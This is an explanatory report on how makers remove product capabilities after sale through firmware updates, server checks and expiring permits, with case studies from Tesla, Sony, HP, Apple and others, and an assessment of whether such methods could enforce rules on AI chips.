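# Removing Product Capabilities After Sale Through Software Updates, and Whether It Could Enforce AI Compute Rules

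## How a product can lose a capability after it is sold

Post-sale revocation means removing or limiting something a product could do when its owner bought it. This is possible because products such as cars, games consoles, printers and loudspeakers now contain computers, and the maker can usually change their software long after the sale. Makers mostly use this ability to fix faults, but some have also used it to switch off features that customers had paid for, or to stop a product from working with another company's parts.

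Researchers and legislators have since proposed the same method for enforcing public rules on AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Examples in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* include Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Whether the method could work for AI chips depends on engineering details that printer owners rarely have to think about.

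### Firmware, drivers and signatures

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a device's hardware. It is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, and it runs before any other software. In a graphics card, it controls settings such as clock speeds and power limits. NIST, the US standards institute, said in 2018 that many devices have firmware that nobody can change, and that owners may rarely or never update the firmware that can be changed.

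A driver is software on the host computer that translates requests from the operating system and other programs into commands for a particular device. A graphics card needs both a driver and firmware to work. The distinction matters for revocation because the driver is a file on the owner's disk, so the owner can usually keep an old copy, while the firmware is inside the device, where the maker can decide in advance what the hardware will accept. A restriction can use either or both. Nvidia used both to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards.

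New versions of either arrive through an update channel. Typically the maker puts the new version on a server, and the device, or a program on the host computer, periodically checks whether the server has a newer version than the one installed. If it does, the device downloads it and either installs it at the next restart or prompts the owner. Some channels need no internet connection, because a technician can install the update from a memory stick. Owners can also decline updates. Deliberately staying on a known version is called pinning, and data-centre operators do it for reasons unrelated to restrictions, since a new driver can break a working system.

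Most makers use digital signatures to keep their devices from accepting firmware from just anyone. The maker generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and builds the public one into every device. To release firmware, it computes a short fingerprint of the file, using a function for which nobody can feasibly find two files with the same result. It combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. The device recomputes the fingerprint from the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can produce a new signature that passes.

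Secure boot repeats this check every time the device starts. A small program that the factory fixed permanently into the chip runs first and checks the signature on the next piece of firmware. If the signature is valid, that piece runs and checks the next one, and so on until the whole system has started. The owner of such a device cannot run a fork, a version of the software that someone other than the vendor maintains, unless the key holder signs it. This restriction depends on the keys. *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers*, Andrew Regenscheid's NIST guidance for server makers, treats them as part of a protected "Root of Trust for Update".

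*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) describes the security aim of these safeguards as protecting a platform against unauthorized changes, detecting those that happen and recovering from attacks. A change is "unauthorized" if the key holder did not approve it, so the check treats an owner restoring a feature that the maker removed the same as a criminal installing malware.

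Signature checks alone do not stop a device from running old firmware, because signatures do not normally expire. Firmware that the maker signed three years ago, with the old feature still in it, carries a valid signature today. Rollback protection blocks old versions with a counter in the device that can only go up, often a row of tiny fuses that the chip burns one by one. The device starts firmware only if the signature is valid and the version number is at least as high as the counter. Once an update raises the counter to 7, versions 1 to 6 will not run on that device again. A device that never receives the update, however, goes on accepting the old versions. Not every device has such a counter. According to an interview in Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193*, NIST's earlier guidelines for the start-up firmware of personal computers recommend rollback protection but do not require it.

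Through attestation, a device can also use its own private key to sign a statement of which device it is and which firmware it runs. A server it connects to can then tell whether the firmware is up to date without relying on the owner's word.

### Four ways to take a capability away

A vendor can use these parts to withdraw a capability in four main ways, which differ in who has to act and therefore in what an owner gains by doing nothing.

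| Method | What has to happen for it to take effect | If the device stays offline |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side check | The device or account contacts the vendor's server, which denies service | Functions that need the server are unavailable anyway; the rest carry on |
| Removing update | The device receives the new version and installs it, often only after the owner agrees | The capability remains |
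| Expiring permit | Nothing; the owner has to renew to prevent the loss | The capability ends when the permit runs out, unless the owner can bring in a new one by hand |
| Withheld updates or services | The owner declines the restriction and later needs something the vendor holds back | The capability remains, while the device misses fixes and new functions |

A server-side check is the quickest way to remove a capability. The vendor changes a rule on its own computers, and every device or account the rule covers immediately loses service. Pinning the device to an old software version does not prevent this, because nothing on the device changes. However, the vendor can refuse only what passes through its servers, such as online play on a console or a message sent over its network. An AI chip in a data centre can multiply matrices without contacting its vendor, so a server-side check would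 not stop it.

An update can remove functions that run entirely on the device, but only once it is installed. If updates install automatically, the device only needs a connection. If the owner has to approve the installation, they can read the release notes and decline. After installation, the owner may be unable to restore the function if the device has secure boot and rollback protection. Vendors often bundle the removal with security fixes, so owners who decline the update also miss those fixes.

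With an expiring permit, an owner who does nothing and stays offline loses what the device can do by itself, whereas under the other methods that owner keeps it. One such proposal is offline licensing, under which an AI chip stops working unless its owner regularly loads a signed permit with a limited usage allowance. The device needs a trustworthy way to measure time or use, since otherwise a permit would never run out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists counters that only go up, secure meters and clocks among the components that such mechanisms draw on. The device also needs the permit check itself. A maker can design the check into new products, but products that customers already have must receive it through an update, which is no better at reaching the device than any other update. If the issuer goes bankrupt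 or its systems fail, devices also stop for owners who have done nothing wrong.

Withholding lets the owner keep the old capability, but only by giving up later updates, online services or compatibility with new software. The effect depends on the product. A printer that works today will probably work the same way in five years without any updates. A chip that has to run new AI software needs new drivers, and an operator with customers needs security fixes, so the pressure on a data centre could be considerable. That pressure builds slowly, however. AI hardware generally lasts several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so a restriction that takes two years to have a serious effect misses a good part of the hardware's life.

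Vendors combine these methods. For example, they may publish an update that removes a capability, then use attestation or a simple version check to deny online services to every device that has not installed it.

### Why governments are interested

Export rules take effect mainly at the time of sale. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence before a seller ships certain chips to certain countries. The rules also cover later transfers abroad, but BIS has to find out about them, and a penalty for the seller does not stop the chip from working. O'Gara and colleagues point to evidence of large-scale diversion of AI chips to countries subject to the controls. They suggest that if chips could reliably report their location, someone could deactivate those in the wrong place, and exporters could keep selling to third countries that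 governments might otherwise add to the controls.

A rule on sales would miss the very large number of chips already sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million "H100-equivalents". This unit of computing power is a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3, so 20 million H100-equivalents does not mean 20 million chips, although press reports often describe it that way.

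Not all of this stock was running, either. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at that date if installation takes three months after delivery, and about 12 million if it takes six. The sales count also includes retired chips, though these are probably few, since most of the stock is recent.

The total has grown since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page with data up to November 2026, the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock tripled during 2025, so customers bought around 13 million of the 20 million that year. At 2.5 times that pace, 2026 would add over 30 million and bring the total to about 50 million, though this is a rough estimate and not a published count. If sales keep growing this fast, a rule that applies only to new chips would soon cover most of the stock, but a year's delay would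 leave many more chips outside it.

Most of this computing power has a known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's ownership data to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to a particular company. (The paper uses the word "chips", but its total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents, so the 78% is most likely a share of computing power.) Of the remainder, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers whom the data do not break down by company, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

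Knowing who owns chips does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total, though it looked just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat tracking new chips and finding existing ones as separate problems. They consider tracking feasible because only a few companies make the essential components. Finding existing chips gets much harder as sites get smaller. Satellite images usually reveal a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, but 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. A restriction inside the chip is attractive here because it could in principle stop a chip that no inspector has found.

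Governments have the least need for remote restrictions on the large known owners, though, because they can send Microsoft or Amazon an order. The method would add most for chips that have been smuggled or whose owners are unknown. Chinese customers own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips, and the same article cites an estimate of more than 100,000 Nvidia chips smuggled into China in 2024.

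### Reach, durability and authority

Past cases and published designs bear on the proposal through three questions.

An update restricts only the devices that receive and install it. If 90% of the devices in a product line connect to the maker's server and 80% of those install the update, 72% carry the restriction. That might satisfy a printer company, but it would be a poor result for a rule about AI chips, partly because the owners with the most to lose from the restriction have the most reason to keep their devices offline or refuse the update. Even 99% coverage of 20 million H100-equivalents would leave 200,000 unrestricted, about twice what Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Those chips would matter more if one owner held them in a single building than if they were scattered among thousands of small owners.

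A restriction added by an update lasts only if signatures, secure boot and rollback protection are all present and stay free of serious faults for years, on hardware that the owner physically possesses. Much also depends on who is trying to undo the restriction and how much they would gain. Hobbyists have tested the protections on consumer products, sometimes with great persistence. O'Gara and colleagues want AI chips to resist tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, and say this still needs research.

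Technically, whoever controls the signing key, or can compel the company that does, can use an update to remove a capability. The mechanism works equally well for a regulator enforcing an export rule and for a manufacturer enforcing its terms of service. O'Gara and colleagues expect that chip companies might welcome the second use, for instance to keep cheaper gaming cards out of AI data centres. Critics of such proposals often speak of a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. A buyer in another country who thinks the maker's government could one day order its use may choose a different supplier.

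## Case reports: features locked or removed in cars, consoles, printers and home devices

Many products are sold with equipment that software disables until the owner pays. This is not post-sale revocation, because the buyer never had a working feature to lose. News reports often confuse the two practices, partly because makers use the same remote connection for both. Tesla has done both with its car batteries.

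### Car features locked at sale

In 2016 and 2017 Tesla sold some Model S and Model X cars with 75 kWh batteries that software limited to a smaller capacity. When Hurricane Irma approached Florida in September 2017, the company sent these cars a temporary update that unlocked their full capacity. Morris (2017), in *How Tesla Is Helping Florida Drivers Escape Hurricane Irma*, reported that the update added about 30 miles of range and would last until 16 September. According to Fortune (2017), Tesla automatically upgraded every 60 kWh Model S and Model X registered in Florida that had the larger battery, and most owners found out when they started the car.

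When Tesla gave some cars extra range during a hurricane, it selected them by model, battery and place of registration, and set the end date in advance. A regulator who wanted to restrict certain chips in certain countries would need much the same ability. But owners had no reason to refuse extra range, so the episode is not evidence of how many would have accepted a restriction.

Carmakers have also sold faster acceleration this way. In late 2019 Tesla began offering owners of one Model 3 version a $2,000 update that cut the 0 to 60 mph time by about half a second. In 2022 Mercedes-Benz announced a $1,200-a-year upgrade for its electric EQE and EQS models in the United States that raised motor output by a fifth or more. The consumer columnist Komando (2026), in *You bought it. They can still switch it off*, likened the Mercedes fee to a toll booth.

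BMW caused a row in July 2022 when the press noticed that its online shops in several countries, including Britain, Germany and South Korea, were selling heated front seats by subscription. The British price was £15 a month, or £350 for permanent use, to unlock heating elements already in the car. Drivers who had ordered heated seats with the car kept them at no extra charge, so BMW had revoked nothing. In September 2023 its sales chief, Pieter Nota, told the magazine *Autocar* that BMW would drop the subscription because few customers had taken it up and many felt they were paying twice. He gave no subscriber numbers. BMW went on selling software features such as parking assistance, and other carmakers were not deterred. Shahzad (2026), in *Car Features You've Already Paid For Can Still End Up Behind A Subscription*, still listed heated seats and extra horsepower among the features carmakers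 charge for in this way.

Some locks affect owners who install other companies' parts. PIRG's *Software lockouts shouldn't be the reason I can't use my car* describes an owner who fitted another maker's tow hitch to a Tesla Model Y and then could not turn on Trailer Mode, which adapts the car's assisted driving to towing. Tesla's own $1,300 hitch was out of stock at the time.

### Battery capacity taken away

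In 2019, after a Model S caught fire in Hong Kong, Tesla reduced battery performance through software updates that changed the charging and temperature settings of Model S and Model X cars. TechSpot's *Tesla agrees to pay $1.5 million in class action battery-throttling lawsuit* quotes the company as saying it did so out of an "abundance of caution". Some owners found that their cars charged more slowly and had less range, and they sued Tesla that August.

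A May 2019 update reduced battery voltage in 1,743 Teslas, all of them Model S sedans, according to court documents reported by Euronews (2021). The cut was 10% for about three months and 7% for another seven, and Tesla restored full capacity in March 2020, according to Green Car Reports. HotHardware's *Tesla To Pay Paltry $1.5 Million Settlement After Throttling Model S EV Batteries* dates the update that restored capacity to May 2020, but ten months from May 2019 ends in March. By the July 2021 settlement, 1,552 cars had their capacity back and Tesla had replaced 57 batteries. The parties expected the remaining 134 to recover gradually with driving. Tesla paid $1.5 million, of which about $1.1 million went to owners, at $625 each, and the rest to legal fees and costs.

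In a second suit in 2023, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of cutting the range of Model S and Model X cars by at least 20% through automatic updates, and said owners would have to pay a third party $500 to $750 to undo the change (Fortune, 2023). If third parties do sell this service, as alleged, the restriction stopped ordinary drivers but not specialists, who could remove it for far less than the price of a new battery.

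Chinese owners call the practice "battery locking", and in 2026 it became the largest recent dispute over removed features. In early May the state broadcaster CCTV reported that complaints on the national consumer platform had nearly quadrupled in a year, to more than 12,000 in March, and that regulators had summoned eight carmakers about it. All eight, including BYD and Tesla, denied the report, according to Zhang and Xiao's *BYD, Tesla, and Six Other Carmakers Deny Report* (2026). CCTV then issued a correction, saying that the summonses dated from 2020 onwards and also concerned sudden acceleration and battery fires. According to the corrected wording, reproduced in Gasgoo's *Who "Stole" Your EV's Range?*, regulators had investigated three companies over those years, and two had withdrawn disputed updates and promised to restore performance. The national carmakers' association said the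 authorities had taken no enforcement action over battery locking.

Nobody knows how many cars are affected. The 12,000 figure comes from the story that CCTV had to correct. Zhang and Xiao also cite 280 active cases on one complaints site and 45,691 on another, but these figures can hardly measure the same thing.

Gasgoo cites owners whose cars, rated for 500 km, barely reached 300 km after an update, and whose fast charging time rose from 40 minutes to 70. Dealers blamed winter temperatures. Cold and age do reduce range, so some of these owners are probably wrong to blame the update. But carmakers have a motive to lock part of a battery's capacity, because a battery that never fully charges or empties ages more slowly. In China they must generally replace a battery free of charge if it loses more than 20% of its capacity within eight years or 120,000 km, which costs an estimated 30,000 to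 50,000 yuan. An owner who suspects a lock has little evidence, because the carmaker holds the charging records and the update history.

WM Motor capped the charging voltage and power of its EX5 through a software update after several of the cars caught fire, which drew criticism from the China Consumers Association. Since February 2025, Chinese regulators have told carmakers not to use updates to hide defects or avoid liability. A national standard with safety tests for vehicle updates took effect on 1 October 2026.

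### Features removed from resold cars

Tesla sold a used 2017 Model S to a dealer at auction on 15 November 2019. The car had two driver-assistance packages, Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability, worth $8,000 together. Three days later, Tesla audited the car remotely and marked both packages for removal. Jalopnik's *Tesla Remotely Removes Autopilot Features From Customer's Used Tesla Without Any Notice* (2020) reports that Tesla's sale documents for the dealer did not mention a removal. Tesla's customer service later told the new owner that the car had been "incorrectly configured" with options nobody had paid for, and offered to sell them again.

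An update on 18 December removed the packages, two days before the dealer's customer bought the car. The dealer had noticed, but both dealer and customer assumed it was a fault that the next update would fix. Tesla restored the features after a week of press coverage but never made an official statement, according to The Next Web's *Tesla finally returns Autopilot to second-hand Model S owner* (2020).

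There were probably other such cars. The Next Web found forum posts from drivers who had received Autopilot without paying for it, and noted that Tesla had been correcting these errors for a couple of years. The dealer also told Jalopnik that Tesla removed a fast-acceleration package from a second car 60 days after the sale.

A similar dispute in 2022 concerned a 2013 Model S whose original 60 kWh battery Tesla had replaced under warranty with a 90 kWh one. The car was on its third owner when Tesla noticed the mismatch, called it a configuration error and remotely limited the battery to 60 kWh, which reduced the car's range by about 80 miles. InsideEVs' *Tesla Backtracks On Asking $4.5K To Unlock Model S Range After Web Outrage* relies partly on the account of Jason Hughes, who runs a Tesla parts business and said the car's logs confirmed the story. Tesla first asked for $4,500 to lift the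 limit but backed down after the complaint spread online.

In both disputes, Tesla found that a car didn't match its sales records and assumed the records were right. A vendor enforcing a rule on AI chips would face the same problem, since chips also change owners, and a wrong database entry could lead it to disable equipment that the owner holds lawfully. Tesla could fix its mistakes one car at a time because it made few of them and the owners knew whom to complain to.

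### The PlayStation 3

Sony's PlayStation 3, which went on sale in November 2006, had a menu option called "Install Other OS" that let owners run another operating system, usually Linux, alongside Sony's own. Sony left the option out of the slimmer model it released in September 2009. In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz announced a partial breach of the console's protections. On 28 March Sony announced that a firmware update would remove the option from the older consoles as well, citing security concerns. The update, version 3.21, came out on 1 April.

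PlayStation 3 owners could refuse the update, but Sony said that those who did would be unable to sign in to the PlayStation Network, and so unable to play online. They would also be unable to play new games or Blu-ray films that required version 3.21 or later, watch copy-protected video from a media server, or receive further improvements. Owners who accepted the update lost the other operating system and any data stored with it. Refusing meant giving up more over time, because each new game was more likely to need the newer firmware.

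The effect on owners depended on how they used the console. The US Air Force Research Laboratory was then building a computing cluster from about 1,700 PlayStation 3s, which were a cheap source of processing power. The cluster didn't need online games, so the laboratory could stay on the old firmware. Spares were harder to get, because a console returned from repair would probably have the new firmware, and new ones in shops lacked the option. Of all the owners in these cases, the laboratory is the closest to a data-centre operator, because it ran its own software, kept its machines off the vendor's network and lost little by declining the update.

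Sony never restored the Linux option, and removing it did not make the console secure. At the end of 2010 the hacker group fail0verflow showed that an error in how Sony produced its digital signatures had exposed its private keys. After Hotz published a key in January 2011, owners could run software that Sony had not approved. Fail0verflow argued that skilled people had mostly left the console alone until Sony removed Linux. The group had an interest in making this claim, which is hard to test, although the timing fits.

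Console owners in the United States began suing Sony in April 2010. A district court dismissed the case in 2011, and an appeals court revived part of it in 2014. The judge rejected a first settlement, then approved a second in 2018, eight years after the update. Sony paid $3.75 million under the second settlement, with up to $65 per claimant. The settlement covered buyers of roughly 10 million consoles, so Sony paid less than 40 cents per console.

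### HP printers

On 13 September 2016, many HP OfficeJet printers stopped accepting ink cartridges made by other companies. The cause was a feature HP calls "dynamic security", which checks the chip on each cartridge and rejects those without an HP chip or circuitry. HP changes the check from time to time through firmware updates. A Dutch ink seller, 123inkt, received many complaints that day and concluded that HP had written the date into firmware that the printers had installed months earlier. If so, owners who began refusing updates on 13 September were too late, because the restriction was already installed and nothing had prompted them to object sooner.

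Two weeks later, HP apologised for communicating badly but defended the feature. It then offered optional firmware without it, which owners had to find and install themselves. HP did not say how many printers the change had reached. In 2018 it settled a US class action for $1.5 million and agreed not to restore dynamic security on the printers involved. In 2020 Italy's competition authority fined the company €10 million, partly because HP had not made the restriction clear to buyers.

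Both outcomes dealt with disclosure and with particular models, and HP kept the feature in newer printers, whose packaging now mentions it. Further US lawsuits followed over updates from 2020 onwards. One ended in 2025 with no payment to printer owners, but HP agreed to let owners of 21 models decline updates that contain dynamic security. HP says the checks protect print quality, its intellectual property and the printer's security. HP also sells ink by subscription, and those cartridges stop printing when the customer cancels, even if they are full. Because the subscription includes that condition from the start, it doesn't remove a capability, unlike an update that makes a printer reject cartridges it previously accepted.

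### Home devices

In July 2025, Echelon Fitness, a maker of exercise bikes and rowing machines, released firmware that requires its machines to contact the company's servers before they will work fully. Before the update, owners could use basic workout functions without a connection. The update also shut out QZ, an independent program that had linked Echelon machines to other fitness services for more than five years. Its developer, Roberto Viola, wrote that QZ had probably helped sell thousands of the machines. Fight to Repair's *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control* quotes owners who said the update installed itself without clear notice.

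The Snoo, a $1,695 motorised bassinet, is a milder case. In June 2024 its maker, Happiest Baby, announced that several advertised functions, including sleep tracking and a weaning mode, would move to a subscription costing $19.99 a month. People who had already bought the bassinet kept these functions, but anyone who bought it second-hand would have to pay. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG (2024) pointed out that babies outgrow a bassinet within months, so many owners count on selling it. The subscription therefore lowers the resale value for original owners, even though they keep the functions themselves.

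Several companies have withdrawn functions on a larger scale, and Amazon's is the biggest such case from 2026, judging by the range of products. In April it told customers by email that Kindles and Fire tablets from 2012 or earlier would lose access to new books in May. A buyer filed a proposed class action on 23 July. *Amazon Illegally 'Bricked' Older Kindle Models, Class Action Suit Claims* (DeRicco, 2026) summarises the complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges that owners who reset one of these devices, or try to register it to a new account, cannot use it at all. No court has ruled on this claim.

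| Product and date | What changed | How the change arrived | Reported number | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoo bassinet, 15 July 2024 | Some functions became a paid service for second-hand owners | Change to the company's own service | Not reported | No; earlier buyers exempt |
| Futurehome smart-home hub, mid-2025 | Local control stops unless the owner pays $117 a year | Firmware update, after new owners bought the bankrupt company | About 30,000 customers | None reported |
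| Echelon exercise machines, July 2025 | Offline use and outside apps stopped working | Firmware update | Not reported | None reported |
| Belkin Wemo plugs and switches, January 2026 | App, remote access and voice control ended on older devices | Server shutdown, with six months' notice | Not reported | No; partial refunds for devices under warranty |
| Kindle and Kindle Fire, May 2026 | No buying, borrowing or downloading of new content | Amazon's servers refuse the device | 13 models | None reported; lawsuit pending |

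Futurehome went furthest, because its new owners used an update to stop the hub from working inside the home without the company. Before the update, a server shutdown would not have disabled it. Komando describes the hub as little more than a manual switch for owners who don't pay. Amazon and Belkin made their changes on their own servers, so Belkin's Wemo plugs still pass electricity.

### What the sample leaves out

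All of these cases became public because owners complained and a journalist, campaigner or lawyer took notice, so they do not show how often vendors remove features or how often owners mind. Removals that few people noticed, or that most owners welcomed, do not lead to lawsuits. Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG also mention products whose support ended more quietly. Ecobee, for example, supported its first smart thermostat for 16 years and assured customers that it would still control their heating afterwards.

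The selection of cases especially distorts the picture of reversals. Tesla gave way over the two resold cars after the stories spread online, and HP offered its optional firmware after two weeks of public anger. An owner with the same complaint but no publicity might have got nothing, as Tesla's offer to sell the packages again suggests. The cases also don't show the share of devices that received an update and installed it, which is the figure that matters most for a rule on AI chips. Even for the PlayStation 3, where refusing the update had a clear consequence, the settlement gives the number of consoles covered but not the number of owners who refused. Surveys and experiments on why people decline updates come closer to measuring that share.

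A single case can establish that something is possible. Vendors have removed functions that ran entirely on the owner's device, remotely limited individual machines, and apparently sent out a restriction months before it took effect.

### What the law allows

American consumer law has no specific rule against removing a feature after sale. The September 2024 letter, which 17 groups signed, asked the FTC to set one out. The groups called the practice "software tethering" and wanted five things:

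- a guaranteed minimum support period on the packaging
- core functions that go on working without a connection or further updates
- tools that let people reuse a device once support ends
- legal protection for outsiders who adapt abandoned devices
- a programme to teach manufacturers to design for long life

The second request is the opposite of offline licensing, which relies on permits that expire. The groups had ovens and thermostats in mind, and data-centre chips are business products, but a legislature that adopted the principle broadly would have to exempt those permits.

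The FTC's general powers rest on a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. According to the law firm Debevoise's analysis of the letter, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decision to buy. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. A maker that removes a feature it advertised seems open to both charges, though a safety reason like Tesla's in 2019 would help it answer the charge of unfairness.

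The FTC has rarely pursued such cases. In 2016 its staff investigated Nest, then a sister company of Google, for shutting down the Revolv home hub. K&L Gates' *Consumer Groups Request FTC Action on Software Issues for Connected Devices* (2024) quotes the FTC's closing letter, which said staff were concerned that "reasonable consumers would not expect the Revolv hubs to become unusable". Staff closed the case without action because Nest had sold few hubs and was refunding buyers.

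The 2024 letter did not produce a rule either. Two months later, the FTC's staff published a study of 184 connected products, from phones to door locks. For nearly 89% of them, the manufacturer's web pages did not disclose how long software support would last, according to FTC (2024). Debevoise had predicted that the FTC would do little more than this before the change of president in January 2025, and thought a formal rule unlikely under any leadership. The FTC had completed fewer than ten rules under the relevant procedure since 1975, taking an average of six years each. In March 2025, Consumer Reports, U.S. PIRG and two other organisations proposed a model bill to legislators that would require manufacturers to disclose how long they will support a device.

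EU law is more specific, but its rules on unwelcome changes don't cover these cases. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers software, streaming and similar services. Suppliers may make changes beyond those needed to keep the product working as agreed only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, and only at no extra cost to the consumer. If a change harms the consumer's use in more than a minor way, the consumer can leave the contract within 30 days, unless the supplier lets them keep the old version. But the directive excludes software sold as part of a physical product, such as a printer's firmware. That falls under a companion directive on the sale of goods, which requires sellers to provide necessary updates for as long as a buyer can reasonably expect but has no matching rule on unwelcome changes. An owner would have to argue that the update left the product short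 of what the seller had promised. One British buyer of a PlayStation 3 argued something similar in 2010, under an older directive, and got about a fifth of the price back from Amazon.

Newer EU rules on unfair commercial practices come closer. Since 27 September 2026 they have banned traders from withholding the fact that an update will make a product work less well, or that a product will work less well with other makers' consumables. The second ban covers roughly what HP's customers complained of in 2016. Under these rules, a company can still remove a feature if it announces the removal.

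Owners who want a feature back may run into copyright law. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Firmware is such a work, so the ban can apply even to someone who only wants an exercise bike to work as it did before an update. Courts have set some limits. In 2004 a federal appeals court lifted an order that the printer maker Lexmark had won under the Act against Static Control, whose chips let other companies' cartridges work in Lexmark printers.

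Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also exempt particular uses, and current exemptions cover the repair of many consumer devices. These exemptions apply only to bypassing a lock. The Act separately bans distributing tools for doing so, and the Librarian cannot exempt that. In 2025 the developer Ricky Witherspoon restored offline use on Echelon bikes and won a $20,000 bounty from a foundation co-founded by the repair campaigner Louis Rossmann. Because of the legal risk, Witherspoon did not release the software, so other owners could not use it.

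A vendor or government that restricted AI chips by update could use the same ban against anyone in the United States who sold a way around the restriction. Sony used the Act against Hotz, who lived in New Jersey, and the two settled within three months. Someone running smuggled chips in another country would have much less to fear from an American court.

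## Case reports: messaging apps cut off from another company's network

Sony and HP had to get new firmware onto machines their customers already owned. The owner of a messaging network doesn't have to, because every message passes through its servers and it controls what they accept. AOL in 1999, and Apple and Twitter in 2023, used this control to shut out apps that other companies had written for their services. All three succeeded, although AOL and Apple had to block the apps repeatedly.

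### Beeper Mini

iMessage is the messaging service that comes with Apple's phones and computers. Messages between Apple users go through Apple's servers with end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender and the recipient can read them, and they appear in blue bubbles. Apple has never released an Android version. In 2023, when an iPhone user wrote to an Android phone, Apple's app fell back on SMS, the old text-message standard. Those messages appeared in green, had no encryption and carried only grainy video.

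Beeper released an Android app called Beeper Mini on 5 December 2023 to close this gap. It built on the work of a 16-year-old student and security researcher who had figured out how iMessage communicates with Apple's servers. Android users' phone numbers turned blue on their friends' iPhones, and they got read receipts, full-resolution pictures and encryption for $1.99 a month after a free week. They didn't need an Apple device or account. Beeper counted more than 100,000 downloads in the first 48 hours.

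Beeper Mini stopped working on Friday 8 December, three days after its launch. The next day Apple confirmed that it had blocked "techniques that exploit fake credentials" and promised further changes, as Gurman reported in *Apple says it shut down the Beeper Mini app* (2023).

Beeper restored the service three times, mostly on worse terms. The version of 11 December was free, because the company was not comfortable charging during the chaos, but users had to sign in with an Apple account, and their messages came from an email address instead of a phone number. On 13 December iMessage failed again for some users, and a workaround followed within hours, according to Android Central's *Beeper Mini is down for some after Apple vowed to protect iMessage*. Five days later about 60% of Beeper's users had no access, as Android Authority reported in *Beeper vs Apple battle intensifies* (2023). The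 last fix, around 21 December, required a Mac or an old iPhone, which Beeper Mini had originally let people do without.

Beeper gave up with that release. Migicovsky wrote in Beeper's *Moving Forward* that the company could not win a "cat-and-mouse game" against a company as large as Apple. Each failure had cost Beeper credibility, and it had no plans to respond if Apple blocked the new version too. It published its iMessage code for anyone who wanted to continue the work.

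In January 2024, 30 people who had connected Beeper through their own Macs found that Apple had barred those computers from iMessage, according to Tom's Guide's *RIP Beeper Mini*. Apple's support staff cited spam. The owners' accounts still worked on their other devices, so iDrop News, in *Beeper Mini Throws in the Towel*, suggested that Apple had not meant to punish anyone and had probably detected the same registration on more than one machine. Apple began restoring the Macs on 24 January, two days after the *New York Times* asked about them, as Android Central reported in *Beeper drops iMessage integration after Apple bans linked Macs*. Beeper stopped accepting new iMessage connections and then withdrew Beeper Mini from Google's app store. Automattic, the owner of WordPress.com, bought the company that April.

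Those 30 Macs are the only clear example of post-sale revocation in this case, since their owners had bought computers that came with iMessage, though they had used it in a way Apple didn't allow. Apple reversed itself after a journalist got involved, as Tesla did with the resold cars.

### Security and competition

Apple argued that Beeper's methods could expose metadata (records of who writes to whom, and when) and enable spam and phishing. It also told Gurman that it could not verify whether messages sent through unauthorised systems were end-to-end encrypted. Beeper replied that its app made people on both sides safer, because the alternative was SMS, which has no encryption. It offered to show all its code to an outside security firm and to mark every message from its users so that Apple could filter them out.

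The digital-rights group EFF sided with Beeper and pointed out that Apple had once done something similar when it worked out Microsoft Office's file formats so that its own programs could open them. Apple gave no example in its statement of a user who had been harmed. Its concern about spam is harder to dismiss because the method was public. Spammers could have used it as easily as Beeper, and Apple had no contract with any of them.

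Apple had a commercial reason too. In 2013 its software chief, Craig Federighi, wrote that iMessage on Android would "remove an obstacle to iPhone families giving their kids Android phones". In 2016 another executive forwarded an email to the chief executive, Tim Cook, warning that offering iMessage on Android "will hurt us more than help us". These emails show that senior managers saw iMessage as a way to keep customers, but they are years older than Beeper Mini, so they do not prove why Apple blocked it.

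### What the antitrust authorities made of it

In December 2023, two senators and two House members, from both parties, asked the Justice Department to investigate Apple for disabling Beeper Mini. They wrote that the move would "harm competition, eliminate choices for consumers" and discourage investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Ask DOJ to Probe Apple for Shuttering iMessage Apps* (2023).

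The U.S. Department of Justice, which was already investigating Apple, sued the company in March 2024 for monopolising the smartphone market, together with 16 state and district attorneys general. Messaging is one of five examples in the department's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), which devotes one paragraph of its 91 pages to Beeper, without naming it. In that paragraph, the department wrote that Apple had stopped a developer from fixing messaging between iPhones and Android phones, and had made its own customers less secure by rejecting encryption across the two systems. Most of the messaging argument rests on older conduct, such as Apple's refusal to let other companies' iPhone apps send or receive SMS.

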